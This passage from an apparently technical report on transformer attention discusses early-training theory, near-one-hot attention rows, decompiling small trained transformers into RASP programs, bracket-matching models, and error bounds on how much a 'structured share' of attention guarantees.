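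The proof covers only the start of training, when the output weights grow in proportion to the number of training steps. The attention scores start near zero and grow roughly as the fourth power of that number. Attention therefore stays nearly uniform, and any share of it that follows simple patterns would be close to chance.

In experiments, the formulas remained informative for longer. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights never fell below 0.998. At a learning rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data. The model still predicted poorly at that point, as its loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing among all 3,000 words, to 5.35, or guessing among about 210.

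In Pythia 1.4B, a standard language model, the attention weights also matched the formulas closely early in training, except in the first layer. They began to diverge from the formulas within the first 512 steps, and heads in a middle layer became different from one another sooner than heads near the input or output. The theory therefore describes attention early in training and does not predict the structured share of a fully trained model.

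### Are attention rows nearly one-hot?

A row of attention weights is one-hot if a single key receives all the weight. Rows in D'Angelo and colleagues' first layer are one-hot in the limit, as are those in any program step that selects one key. A structured share cannot show whether trained heads have one-hot rows, because a row that divides its weight between the first, previous and identical tokens is fully structured but far from one-hot.

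Softmax makes one-hot rows harder to produce in long texts. If one of *n* keys is to receive a weight *w* and the others have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by

$$\ln\frac{w\,(n-1)}{1-w}$$

For a weight of 0.9, the gap is 6.8 with 100 keys and 9.1 with 1,000.

Figures from earlier sections show that many attention rows are not one-hot. If all rows were one-hot, the first token's average weight would equal the share of rows in which it has the largest weight. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues measured an average weight of 52 percent and a share of 76 percent. In rows where the first token has the largest weight, that weight therefore averages at most 0.52/0.76, or 0.68. In their smaller model, the average weight is 46 percent and the share is 53 percent, which allows an average of up to 0.87 in those rows.

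The census of Mistral-7B allows a similar check. Suppose every query gave at least 0.9 of its attention to one key. Any query that gave sinks less than 0.9 would then have its main key elsewhere and could give sinks at most 0.1. Half of the heads give sinks 0.9 or more on at most 3.8 percent of queries, and the next quarter do so on at most 22.6 percent. Even if the remaining quarter attended only to sinks, sinks would receive at most about 39 percent of all attention. Oskin measured 59.8 percent, so many queries must divide their attention between sinks and other keys.

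A nearly one-hot row may also be weak evidence of selection. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink and 0.001 to each of 100 other keys, it weights all the keys that carry information equally. One-hot attention is also not always necessary for a precise computation, because a multilayer perceptron can sharpen a diffuse result afterwards, as in the sorting program in the next experiment.

### Rewriting trained models as programs

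Theories of RASP show what transformers can compute, but a trained model could solve the same task differently. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* by converting small trained models into programs. The models follow GPT-2's design, with learned position vectors.

As in Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2, a first-layer attention score splits into four parts, one for each pairing of the query's token or position with the key's token or position. The method turns each part into a select statement with its own table of scores. It does the same for later layers, where every route through earlier heads needs separate statements. The full program has 56 lines for one layer with four heads and 16,201,616 lines for four layers with four heads each.

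The researchers then shortened the programs in several steps:

1. They replaced each normalisation step with a fixed linear operation.
2. They removed every part that had little effect on the model's predictions.
3. Where possible, they replaced the remaining tables with ready-made rules such as "same token" or "one position back".

A program passed if it agreed with the model on at least 90 percent of inputs. The two agreed on an input if they made the same prediction at every position that counted in training. The models had trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, while the test inputs had up to 150. For finding the most frequent token in a list, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to the same three lines.

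For each task, the researchers took the model that did best on longer inputs:

| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | 11 | 17 |
| Model handles longer inputs | 8 | 14 |
| Of these, converted to a short program | 8 | 9 |
| Model fails on longer inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Of these, converted to a short program | 0 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying with repeated tokens, binary addition, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones. For copying a list without repeats, the method recovered the induction mechanism, with one select statement for each of its two steps.

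Only 34 percent of the attention steps (select statements) in the successful programs reduced to a ready-made rule. In the sorting program, for example, each number attends most strongly to the smallest number above it, which is a clear rule but neither positional nor a match between identical tokens. A multilayer perceptron then sharpens the result to a single number. So even where the RASP theory succeeds, the categories in this report could miss much of the attention.

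The link between being reducible to a short program and handling longer inputs is strong but not exact. The researchers trained ten models per task from different random starts. On copying lists without repeated token pairs, all ten models handled longer lists, but only seven could be reduced to short programs. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two models could be reduced, although none of the ten handled longer inputs well. Six other models were almost perfect on short inputs and failed on long ones. When the program had to match the model only on short inputs, three of these six could be reduced and three still could not. Near-perfect accuracy on short inputs can therefore come from a computation that this method cannot reduce to a short program.

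Conversion failed for five formal languages where a model handled longer inputs. In all five, the fixed normalisation changed the model's predictions too much. One of these languages consists of balanced brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded for maximum depths of two, four and twelve, so the failure at three probably reflects the particular model rather than the task.

Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a simple program, because its training text is too varied. They consider it plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a likely example.

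### One bracket task, many attention patterns

The program for brackets nested up to four deep spreads attention evenly over the tokens. With "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one, in the string "aab" the start token gets a quarter of the attention, the two "a" tokens together get half, and the "b" gets a quarter. The share for "a" exceeds the share for "b" by a quarter, which equals the start token's share, so one bracket is open. A multilayer perceptron uses this comparison to determine which brackets can come next.

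With several types of bracket, the model must also choose the right type of closing bracket. An obvious solution is to attend to the last bracket still open. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of two bracket types, nested up to four deep. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97 percent of the time, but most did not show the expected pattern. Their attention varied with the random initialization, the learning rate and the position encoding.

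To measure this variation, the researchers summed the squared differences between two models' attention patterns on the same 16 brackets. Over 40 random starts, the average was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. These averages show that one model's attention pattern is a poor predictor of another's, even when both solve the task. They are not large in absolute terms, since two one-hot rows with different keys already differ by 2.

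Wen and colleagues also proved that these solutions must all meet one condition if the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. A matched pair of brackets must not affect later predictions, so the two brackets' contributions to the second layer's output must cancel. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that spreads attention evenly. Models that came closer to meeting it did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and training that encouraged cancellation improved their accuracy. Attention shares alone cannot show whether the contributions cancel, because that also depends on the value vectors.

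### What a share guarantees for one head

For a single query, a large structured share does give a mathematical guarantee. Let *ε* be the residual, *o<sub>S</sub>* the average value vector over the structured keys, weighted by their attention, and *o<sub>R</sub>* the same average over the other keys. The head's output before its final matrix is then

$$o = (1-\varepsilon)\,o_S + \varepsilon\, o_R$$

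If the head ignored the other keys and kept the same proportions among the structured ones, its output would be *o<sub>S</sub>*. The difference is

$$\lVert o - o_S\rVert = \varepsilon\,\lVert o_R - o_S\rVert \le \varepsilon D$$

where *D* is the largest distance between any two value vectors in the row. The inequality holds because two averages cannot be farther apart than the two most distant vectors that go into them. With a residual of 0.05 and a *D* of 2, ignoring the residual moves the output by at most 0.1.

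Whether 0.1 is small depends on the length of the output. For example, a sink with a value vector of length 0.05 might get 0.95 of the attention, while a key with a perpendicular value vector of length 1 gets the rest. Ignoring that key changes the output by about 0.05, and the output that remains is only about that long. Sinks therefore raise the structured share while making the guarantee less useful.

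The guarantee also assumes that we know how the head divides its attention among the structured keys. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B has a residual close to zero, but no fixed division describes it, because it attends to the previous token after an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. If we assumed that 99 percent of its attention went to the start token at every query, the average error would be small, but the prediction would be completely wrong after each apostrophe.

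### From one head to a whole model

A small error in one layer changes the input to all later layers. Suppose that each of *L* layers adds an error of at most *e* and can enlarge the errors it receives by a factor of at most *K*. The final error is then at most

$$e\,(1 + K + K^2 + \cdots + K^{L-1})$$

With 32 layers and an error of 0.01 in each, the limit is 0.32 if *K* is 1 but more than 8,600 if *K* is 1.5. Errors may cancel in practice, so the larger limit does not mean the model will fail, but it is too high to guarantee that the total error stays small.

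Errors can grow because they change both later attention and the values it carries. Huang and colleagues' 2024 framework addresses this by rounding attention scores to a fixed number of digits, so tiny changes usually disappear before the softmax.

Averaging over queries weakens the guarantee further. A head with a structured share of 95 percent has an average residual of 0.05, but the residual could be 0.5 for as many as 10 percent of its queries, or 1 for as many as 5 percent. In a model with 1,024 such heads, about 51 could attend entirely outside the named categories at every token, with a different set each time.

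The same arithmetic applies to routes through the layers. Suppose that every query in every layer has a structured share of 95 percent. In an attention-only model with 32 layers, the routes that use only structured attention carry

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

of the total influence. The other 81 percent passes through at least one key outside the categories. With a residual stream and *λ* = 0.3 in every layer, the figure falls to 38 percent, which is still far more than the 5 percent residual in each layer.

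### Large shares without support, small shares without refutation

A large share supports a theory only if the theory's predictions depend on the attention that the share covers. Wu and colleagues' theorem depends on the smallest weights, because its proof needs every earlier token to receive some attention in every layer. If each head gave all its attention to the previous token, the structured share would be 100 percent, but the theorem would not apply. After 32 layers, the last token of a 2,048-token text could not draw on any token more than 32 positions back.

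The associations that Im and colleagues describe raise a similar problem. If a trained head gave 95 percent of its attention to the first and previous tokens, the link between "fish" and "pond" would have to appear in the remaining 5 percent. A higher structured share would leave less attention in which to look for the link, but we could not tell from the share whether the link was there.

A small share is equally weak evidence against a theory that needs only a few heads. If all the attention of one of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads went to induction targets, the model's induction share would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The 0.7 percent that Oskin measured for literal matches equals all the attention of about seven heads. In Pythia 410M, removing 11 of 384 heads eliminated the model's success on Xu's induction test.

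Even within one head, a key can be essential while receiving no more than a chance share of the attention. In the bracket program, the start token receives 1 percent of the attention after 99 brackets, the same as every other token. Without it, "aab" and "aabaab" would have the same average, two thirds "a" and one third "b", although the first string has one open bracket and the second has two.
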